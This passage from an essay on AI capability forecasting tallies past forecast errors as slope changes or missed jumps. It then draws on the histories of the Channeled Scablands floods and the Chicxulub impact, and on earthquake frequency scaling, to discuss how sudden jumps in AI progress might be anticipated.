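METR's November update supports Naam on one point. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress on tasks with a checkable answer evidently doesn't carry over in full to work that requires judgement, so a forecaster can predict the trend correctly and still overestimate what models can do.

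### Wrong slopes and missed jumps

Sorting these forecasts by their main error gives a rough count.

| Forecast | Direction of error | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters on MATH, 2021 | Too low | Missed jump |
| Steinhardt's forecasters on MMLU, 2021 | Too low | Slope |
| Christiano on Olympiad gold | Too low | Slope |
| Superforecasters on Olympiad gold, 2022 | Too low | Slope |
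| One straight line through ECI scores since 2023 | Too low | Both |
| METR's seven-month doubling time, March 2025 | Too low | Slope |
| *AI 2027* on coding tests for August 2025 | Too high | Slope |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time, August 2025 | Too low | Slope |
| Cotra on the end of 2026, January 2026 | Too low | Slope |

Seven of the nine errors came mainly from getting the slope wrong, one from missing a jump, and one from both. Eight of the nine forecasts were too low. These nine aren't a random sample, since people write about forecasts that went wrong. They leave out Donahue's range of methods and the two contest questions that forecasters got nearly right.

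The errors aren't independent either, because METR, Greenblatt, Cotra and the straight line through the ECI all underestimated much the same acceleration. The result is much closer if we count events instead of forecasts. Since 2021 there have been two slope changes (one in 2024 and one that METR found at Anthropic after October 2025) and two jumps (Minerva's on MATH and the one that came with reasoning models). Mythos Preview may be a third jump.

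The slope changes caused larger forecast errors than the jumps because their effect keeps growing. In the invented example, the old line is 18 points too low after 18 months. The jump accounts for three of those points and the steeper slope for the other 15. The slope's share exceeds the jump's in under four months.

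## How geologists came to accept catastrophes

AI forecasters have had only a few years to learn from the abrupt changes they missed. Geologists had much longer, yet nearly a century after Lyell published his *Principles*, most of them still distrusted any explanation that needed a sudden catastrophe. The discoveries of a flood in the north-western United States and an asteroid impact in Mexico did much to change that.

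### A flood without a source

Much of eastern Washington State is a plateau of basalt under fine wind-blown soil up to 200 feet deep. In long strips across the plateau, the soil is missing and dry channels run through the bare rock. Local people call these strips scablands. In *The Channeled Scablands of the Columbia Plateau* (1923), J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, described canyons hundreds of feet deep, a dry waterfall 400 feet high, and hills of soil with pointed ends facing upstream. Some channels ran straight over the ridges between valleys, which water can cross only after filling a valley to the top. He estimated that the water in one valley had been 150 to 350 feet deep and about a mile wide. He concluded that a flood from the ice sheet to the north had swept some 3,000 square miles.

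In 1925 Bretz named a test that could prove his idea wrong. All the water had to leave through the valleys of the Snake and Columbia rivers, so those valleys had to show signs of a great flood. He followed the signs to Portland, Oregon, in *The Spokane Flood beyond the Channeled Scablands* (Bretz, 1925). At Wallula Gateway, where the water from every channel passed through one gap, the flood had reached 750 feet above the present river. A colleague calculated a flow there of nearly two million cubic metres a second, about ten times that of the Amazon.

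Bretz presented all this in Washington, DC, on 12 January 1927. According to *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker 2008), the audience came mainly from the US Geological Survey, and several members had prepared criticisms. William Alden, who had never visited the channels, doubted that they had all formed at once or that an ice sheet could melt so fast. James Gilluly calculated that neither source Bretz had suggested, sudden warming or a volcano under the ice, could have supplied the water. Oscar Meinzer thought that the Columbia River, swollen by ordinary meltwater, had cut the channels one after another. Four outlets from one basin had floors at about the same height, which suggested that water had poured through all of them together, but Meinzer supposed that later ground movements had happened to bring them level.

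Gilluly was right about both sources. O'Connor, Baker and colleagues (2021) accept in *The Missoula and Bonneville floods* that the missing source was a valid objection, but they consider the objections to the flood's size dogmatic. Meinzer's reply illustrates the difference, because he avoided invoking a catastrophe by assuming a coincidence for which he had no separate evidence.

Joseph Pardee, one of the Survey's own geologists, already knew of a suitable source. In 1910 he had described Glacial Lake Missoula, an ice-age lake in Montana that formed behind an ice dam. It held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water and was some 600 metres deep at the dam. Pardee suggested it to Bretz as the source in 1925, and by 1928 Bretz agreed. At the flow Bretz's colleague had calculated, a lake that size would take about two weeks to drain.

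This didn't end the dispute. In 1938 Richard Foster Flint of Yale argued that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had made the scablands over a long period. He thought that what Bretz took for gravel bars on the bed of an enormous river were the remains of terraces cut by a small one. He pointed to similar scabland along the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had proposed an unusual flood. Thirty years later, Harold Malde showed that an ice-age flood from Lake Bonneville in Utah had scoured that stretch, so Flint's example of ordinary river erosion was also the result of a catastrophe. AI forecasters can make the same mistake if they call a large gain ordinary because an earlier one was just as large, without checking whether the earlier one was a jump.

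### Ripples fifteen metres high

In June 1940, at a meeting in Seattle, Pardee described ridges of gravel on the floor of the old lake. They were shaped like the ripples a current leaves in sand, but were up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart, so the lake must have emptied rapidly. Pardee didn't say where the water had gone, but his listeners worked out that it had crossed the scablands. Flint, who had missed the talk, then led a trip there. At each stop he gave his own explanation, and other geologists replied that a flood from Lake Missoula was the cause. In a 1942 paper, Pardee estimated the peak flow at ten cubic miles an hour, or nearly 12 million cubic metres a second.

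*The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland* (Bretz, 1969) describes the last step towards acceptance. Bretz had expected to find the same ripples in the scablands, and in 1952 aerial photographs showed them at a dozen places where sagebrush had made them hard to recognise from the ground. One set lay on a surface that Flint had called a river terrace, which a small river could have cut, but a small river could not have made ripples several metres high. In 1965 an international party of geologists toured the area and sent Bretz a telegram that ended, "We are now all catastrophists."

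Baker blames much of the delay on Lyell's uniformitarianism, but the dispute also had personal and professional causes. Bretz had sat on Flint's doctoral committee and voted to fail him. Alden, Pardee's superior, warned in 1922 against publishing Pardee's scabland findings too early. Pardee submitted his 1942 paper only after he retired, when it no longer had to pass Alden's review. O'Connor and colleagues point out that most of the important observations were in print by 1930, so a lack of evidence explains little of the forty-year wait.

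Modern estimates of the peak flow at Wallula and downstream range from 5 to 15 million cubic metres a second. These are at least two and a half times the 1925 figure, which seemed outrageous at the time.

### From one flood to dozens

Bretz first thought there had been only one flood. By 1956 he and two colleagues had counted seven, and Waitt (1983), in *Tens of Successive, Colossal Missoula Floods at North and East Margins*, argued for 40 or more. At several sites, beds of coarse flood gravel or sand alternate with beds of fine lake mud. Each mud bed contains 20 to 55 yearly layers, so decades must have passed between floods. O'Connor and colleagues now think there were probably more than a hundred floods.

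Waitt's explanation is that the dam floated. Ice is about nine-tenths as dense as water, so a lake starts to lift an ice dam when

$$h_{\text{water}} \approx 0.9\, h_{\text{ice}}$$

A lake 600 metres deep can lift ice about 670 metres thick. Water then escapes underneath and melts tunnels in the ice, which widen faster as they carry more water. Once the lake has drained, the ice closes the valley again and the lake refills. Small ice-dammed lakes do this today, and Waitt saw no reason why a huge one should have behaved differently. O'Connor and colleagues leave open whether every flood began this way.

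Water flowed into the lake steadily. Waitt estimates that rivers carrying two and a half times as much water as today would have filled it in 54 years, at about 1,250 cubic metres a second. The largest floods left the lake at about 20 million cubic metres a second, 16,000 times the inflow, and this required no change in the inflow. Someone who measured the depth of the lake and the thickness of the ice could have expected the flood years ahead, but charting only the river below the dam would have given no warning.

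The correction from one flood to dozens moved Bretz's theory partway back towards Lyell's view. The floods were violent, but a familiar process produced them repeatedly.

### Iridium in a centimetre of clay

The second case began near Gubbio in Italy, where a layer of clay one centimetre thick separates the last Cretaceous rocks from the first ones after them. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists wanted to know how long the layer had taken to form, so they decided to measure its iridium, a metal about ten thousand times rarer in the Earth's crust than in meteorites. They assumed that fine meteorite dust falls on the sea floor at a constant rate, so a layer that formed slowly should contain more iridium.

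Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, reported far more of it than they had expected. Iridium rose about thirtyfold at the boundary, while none of the other 27 elements they measured even doubled relative to the general pattern. They then tried to explain the result away:

- Clay might simply collect iridium. Two clay layers a little lower in the same rocks contained no detectable amount.
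- The cause might be local to Italy. Iridium rose about 160-fold at the same boundary in Denmark and twentyfold in New Zealand.
- It might have come out of seawater. A sea 100 metres deep could have held only about a twentieth of the iridium in the Danish layer.

They also ruled out a nearby exploding star, which left an asteroid as the best explanation.

A simplified calculation shows how the iridium leads to a size. Let $s$ be the iridium per square centimetre of the layer, $A$ the area of the Earth's surface, $f$ the fraction of a meteorite that is iridium, and $\rho$ the density of the asteroid. If the asteroid's iridium spread evenly over the planet, its mass was $sA/f$ and its diameter was

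$$d = \left(\frac{6\,sA}{\pi f \rho}\right)^{1/3}$$

The Danish layer has about 72 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre, which comes to 370,000 tonnes if the amount was the same worldwide. If half a millionth of the asteroid was iridium and its density was 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre, the asteroid was about 8 kilometres across. Diameter depends on the cube root of mass, so an error in the iridium total changes the estimate much less. If Denmark had eight times as much iridium as the world average, the diameter would still be 4 kilometres. Alvarez and colleagues made four independent estimates, all within 10 ± 4 kilometres. They proposed that the impact threw up about 60 times the asteroid's mass in pulverised rock, and that the dust darkened the sky for several years and stopped plants from growing.

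A crater is usually ten to twenty times as wide as the object that made it, so an asteroid that size should have left one 100 to 200 kilometres across. Nobody identified it for a decade. Two geophysicists, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, had reported a buried circular structure on the coast of Yucatán in 1981, after surveys for the Mexican state oil company, but few people working on the extinction noticed. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues, including Penfield and Camargo, identified the structure, called Chicxulub, as the likely crater. It is about 180 kilometres wide, according to the University of Oregon's *Impacts and Dinosaurs*. The boundary layer also gets thicker towards it, which the University of Texas at Austin's *Experts Reaffirm Asteroid Impact Caused Mass Extinction* (2010) cites as the sign that this was the impact site.

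### The volcanoes in India

Enormous volcanic eruptions were a serious alternative explanation for the extinction. At around the time of the asteroid impact, they covered much of western India with lava, now called the Deccan Traps. Schulte, Alegret and colleagues (2010), in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*, reviewed rocks from around the world and concluded that the impact triggered the extinction. Their evidence was that the debris at the boundary has a composition linking it to Chicxulub, the extinctions begin at that layer, and the pattern of deaths fits the darkness and cooling that impact models predict.

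Later work has mostly strengthened their conclusion. In 2019 two teams, led by Blair Schoene and Courtney Sprain, dated the Deccan lavas much more precisely. Both found eruptions before and after the impact, but disagreed about how much lava erupted at different times. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues compared records of ancient temperature and carbon with models of volcanic gas, and concluded that the main release of gas had ended well before the asteroid struck. Lauren O'Connor and colleagues reported in 2024 that volcanic gases had probably caused a sharp cooling about 30,000 years before the extinction, but that temperatures had recovered by the time it began. The eruptions may still have weakened some species or slowed the recovery from the extinction.

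Either explanation breaks Lyell's rule about intensity, since no human has seen an impact or an eruption on that scale. The impact lasted hours and the eruptions lasted most of a million years, so in the terms used for AI, the impact is a jump and the eruptions are closer to a temporary slope change.

### What persuaded people

| | Scablands | End of the Cretaceous |
|---|---|---|
| A known physical cause | Ice-dammed lakes drain suddenly, as small ones do today | Asteroids strike planets, as craters on the Moon show |
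| A trace that slow processes could not leave | Gravel ripples up to 15 metres high | A spike of iridium in the same thin layer in several parts of the world |
| A source of the right size | A lake of 2,000 cubic kilometres | A crater 180 kilometres wide |

The evidence arrived in a different order in each case. Pardee had described the lake 13 years before Bretz proposed a flood, and the decisive ripples were found last. Alvarez and colleagues found the trace of an impact first, and the crater was identified eleven years later. One kind of evidence was not enough in either case. Bretz had plenty of traces in 1923, but his critics could find a slow explanation for each one separately. After 1928 he also had a cause and a source for the flood, but Flint still used the terraces to argue for a gradual explanation.

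Geologists accepted these catastrophes while still assuming that physical laws are constant, and that assumption allowed them to show that the rates of geological change had varied. Bretz's colleague calculated the flood's flow with Chezy's formula, which engineers use for ordinary channels, and Alvarez and colleagues relied on the chemistry of ordinary meteorites.

Other catastrophes also became easier to recognise. Malde identified the Bonneville flood partly because geologists had just accepted the one in Washington. *J Harlen Bretz the cataclysmic Late Pleistocene mega flooding origin* (Baker, 2023) reports that researchers have since found traces of huge ice-age floods over much of the Earth, and scabland-like landscapes on Mars.

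### Large and small events on one scale

Geologists now treat many rare disasters as the far end of a range that starts with everyday events. Earthquakes are the best-known example. If $N$ is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude $M$ in some region, then roughly

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

where $a$ depends on how active the region is and $b$ is usually close to 1. Each step up in magnitude is therefore ten times rarer, but it releases about 32 times as much energy, so the rare earthquakes do most of the work.

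Suppose a region averages one earthquake of at least magnitude 6 a year. With $b = 1$, it should average one of at least magnitude 7 every ten years and one of at least magnitude 8 every century. A 50-year record has a 61% chance of containing no magnitude 8. A geologist who takes the largest earthquake in such a record as the limit will plan as if a magnitude 8 couldn't happen, while one who extrapolates from the whole range of sizes will give it a 39% chance in the next 50 years. Asteroids follow a similar pattern, with one at least a kilometre across hitting Earth about every half a million years and one at least 10 kilometres across about every 100 million.

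A scale relating the size of events to their frequency is a better answer to Lyell's complaint about invented catastrophes than any Cuvier had, because it gives an expected rate for each size and geologists can test it against small events. The relationship can't extend to ever-larger earthquakes, though, because a fault's length limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce.

### When the suspicion was right

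Geologists had good reasons to be wary of catastrophic explanations. Northern Europe had sheets of unsorted clay and gravel, scratched bedrock, and boulders far from any rock of the same kind. Buckland took some of these as relics of the biblical Flood, and many geologists thought only a great rush of water could explain them. In 1840 the Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz toured Britain with Buckland and argued that ice was responsible, because glaciers in the Alps were visibly scratching rock and carrying boulders in the same way. Buckland came to agree. Agassiz's theory relied on a known process, but at a much larger scale, so it also counted against Lyell's rule about constant intensity.

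Bretz knew this history, and he ended his 1923 paper by remarking that if geologists had fought that battle in the Pacific Northwest, they might have taken another decade to give up the idea of a great flood. Flint, his most prominent opponent, had been through a smaller version of it. In 1882 the Yale geologist James Dana had explained landforms in the Connecticut valley by an immense flood from the melting ice. Flint made part of his early reputation by showing that stagnant ice had shaped them instead. He then went to Washington State and wrongly gave much the same explanation for the landforms there.

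Immanuel Velikovsky is a more extreme case. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he used myths and ancient texts to argue that Jupiter had thrown out the planet Venus, which passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the disasters in the Book of Exodus. He had no workable cause, because no known process could eject a planet from Jupiter and then settle it into a nearly circular orbit within a few centuries. He also had no physical trace, since tree rings and the yearly layers in Greenland's ice cover the period and show no worldwide catastrophe. Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be very hot, but it is hot because of its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere. A forecaster who correctly predicts a jump in AI may have been lucky in the same way, so it matters what cause she gave.

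### What would count as evidence in AI

The AI equivalent of a small ice-dammed lake would be a new training method that works on small models. A laboratory could train small models of several sizes with both the old method and the new one. If the new method matched the old one's performance with a hundredth of the computation at every size, a forecaster would have a known cause for a jump before anyone had built a large model.

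Evidence of an abrupt jump in AI as clear as the giant ripples is harder to find, because many charts look steep for mundane reasons. A large gain on many unrelated tests between two versions of a model made a few weeks apart would be convincing. If progress had been gradual, some of the versions saved during training should have scores in between. Outsiders rarely see those versions, so, like Bretz before the aerial photographs, they have evidence that both sides can interpret in their own favor.

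For an AI model, a source of the right size would be an explanation of where the gain came from, and a calculation like Gilluly's can test it. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, cutting a model's error by 21% takes 100 times as much computation. If a company got that cut after only doubling its computation, something else must explain most of the gain. Few people outside the companies can make this calculation, because the companies rarely disclose how much computation they used.

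A forecaster can look for a jump's cause and source before it happens, but its trace appears only afterwards. Benchmark scores resemble measurements of the river below the dam. Records of computing power, experiments and the efficiency of new methods are closer to measurements of the lake, but nobody knows of an AI equivalent of the nine-tenths rule.

Forecasters could also try to estimate how often AI jumps of different sizes occur. General measures have shown perhaps two jumps of at least four months' progress each since 2023, one with reasoning models and one with Claude Mythos Preview. That is about one every two years. How often to expect a jump ten times as large depends on how quickly jumps become rarer as their size increases.

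| If jumps ten times as large are | A jump of at least 40 months comes every | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 20 years | 22% |
| 100 times rarer | 200 years | 2.5% |

A forecaster can't work out which row to use from two events, one of them doubtful. Seismologists have many thousands of earthquakes to study. AI forecasters would do better to collect small jumps, of a month or two on a single test, because those are common enough to show how frequency falls with size. They would first have to separate small jumps from noise, and the pattern might not extend to large jumps, which could have different causes.

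### Where the analogy fails

Geologists could wait for decisive evidence. The ripples stayed in the gravel until somebody photographed them, the iridium stayed in the clay for 66 million years, and Bretz's critics did no great harm by taking forty years to accept his flood. A future jump has left no traces yet. AI forecasters that demand the same standard of proof will accept a jump only after it has happened, when a government or company may have little time left to prepare. Forecasters therefore have to act on probabilities that a geologist would consider too weak to settle the question.

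Geologists could also inspect the evidence themselves. In the 1930s Bretz ended one debate by inviting his audience to drive out to the scablands. On the way he used a kitchen colander to show them that the soil contained pebbles only below a certain height, which marked how high the water had reached. But much of the best evidence about AI progress belongs to a few companies, which decide what to publish. Even METR's readers can't check most of what it found at Anthropic.

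An AI forecaster also has less reason than a geologist to trust even the assumption that both of Lyell's camps shared, which is that the underlying laws stay the same. Water followed the same physical laws in the ice age as it does now, so Bretz could apply a modern formula to an ancient flood. A scaling law is only a pattern that researchers have found in particular kinds of model, and a new design could follow a different one.

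Finally, forecasts can change what they predict, whereas nothing Bretz wrote could change where the water had gone. For decades, chip companies planned their research around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and this helped keep the trend on course. A technological trend may therefore be smooth partly because people believe in it and schedule their work around it.

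A forecast of a jump can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a dangerous jump if nobody expects one, and that warnings lead governments and companies to take precautions. If forecasters publish a probability $p$, the real chance becomes

$$q = 0.30 - 0.20p$$

A published forecast of 30% will be slightly too high, because the real chance then falls to 24%. Only a forecast of 25% stays correct after people have read it. If companies instead race to get there first, a published forecast makes the jump more likely. In either case, forecasts and outcomes alone will not show who understood the risk, because a forecaster whose warning prevented a jump will have the same score as one who raised a false alarm.
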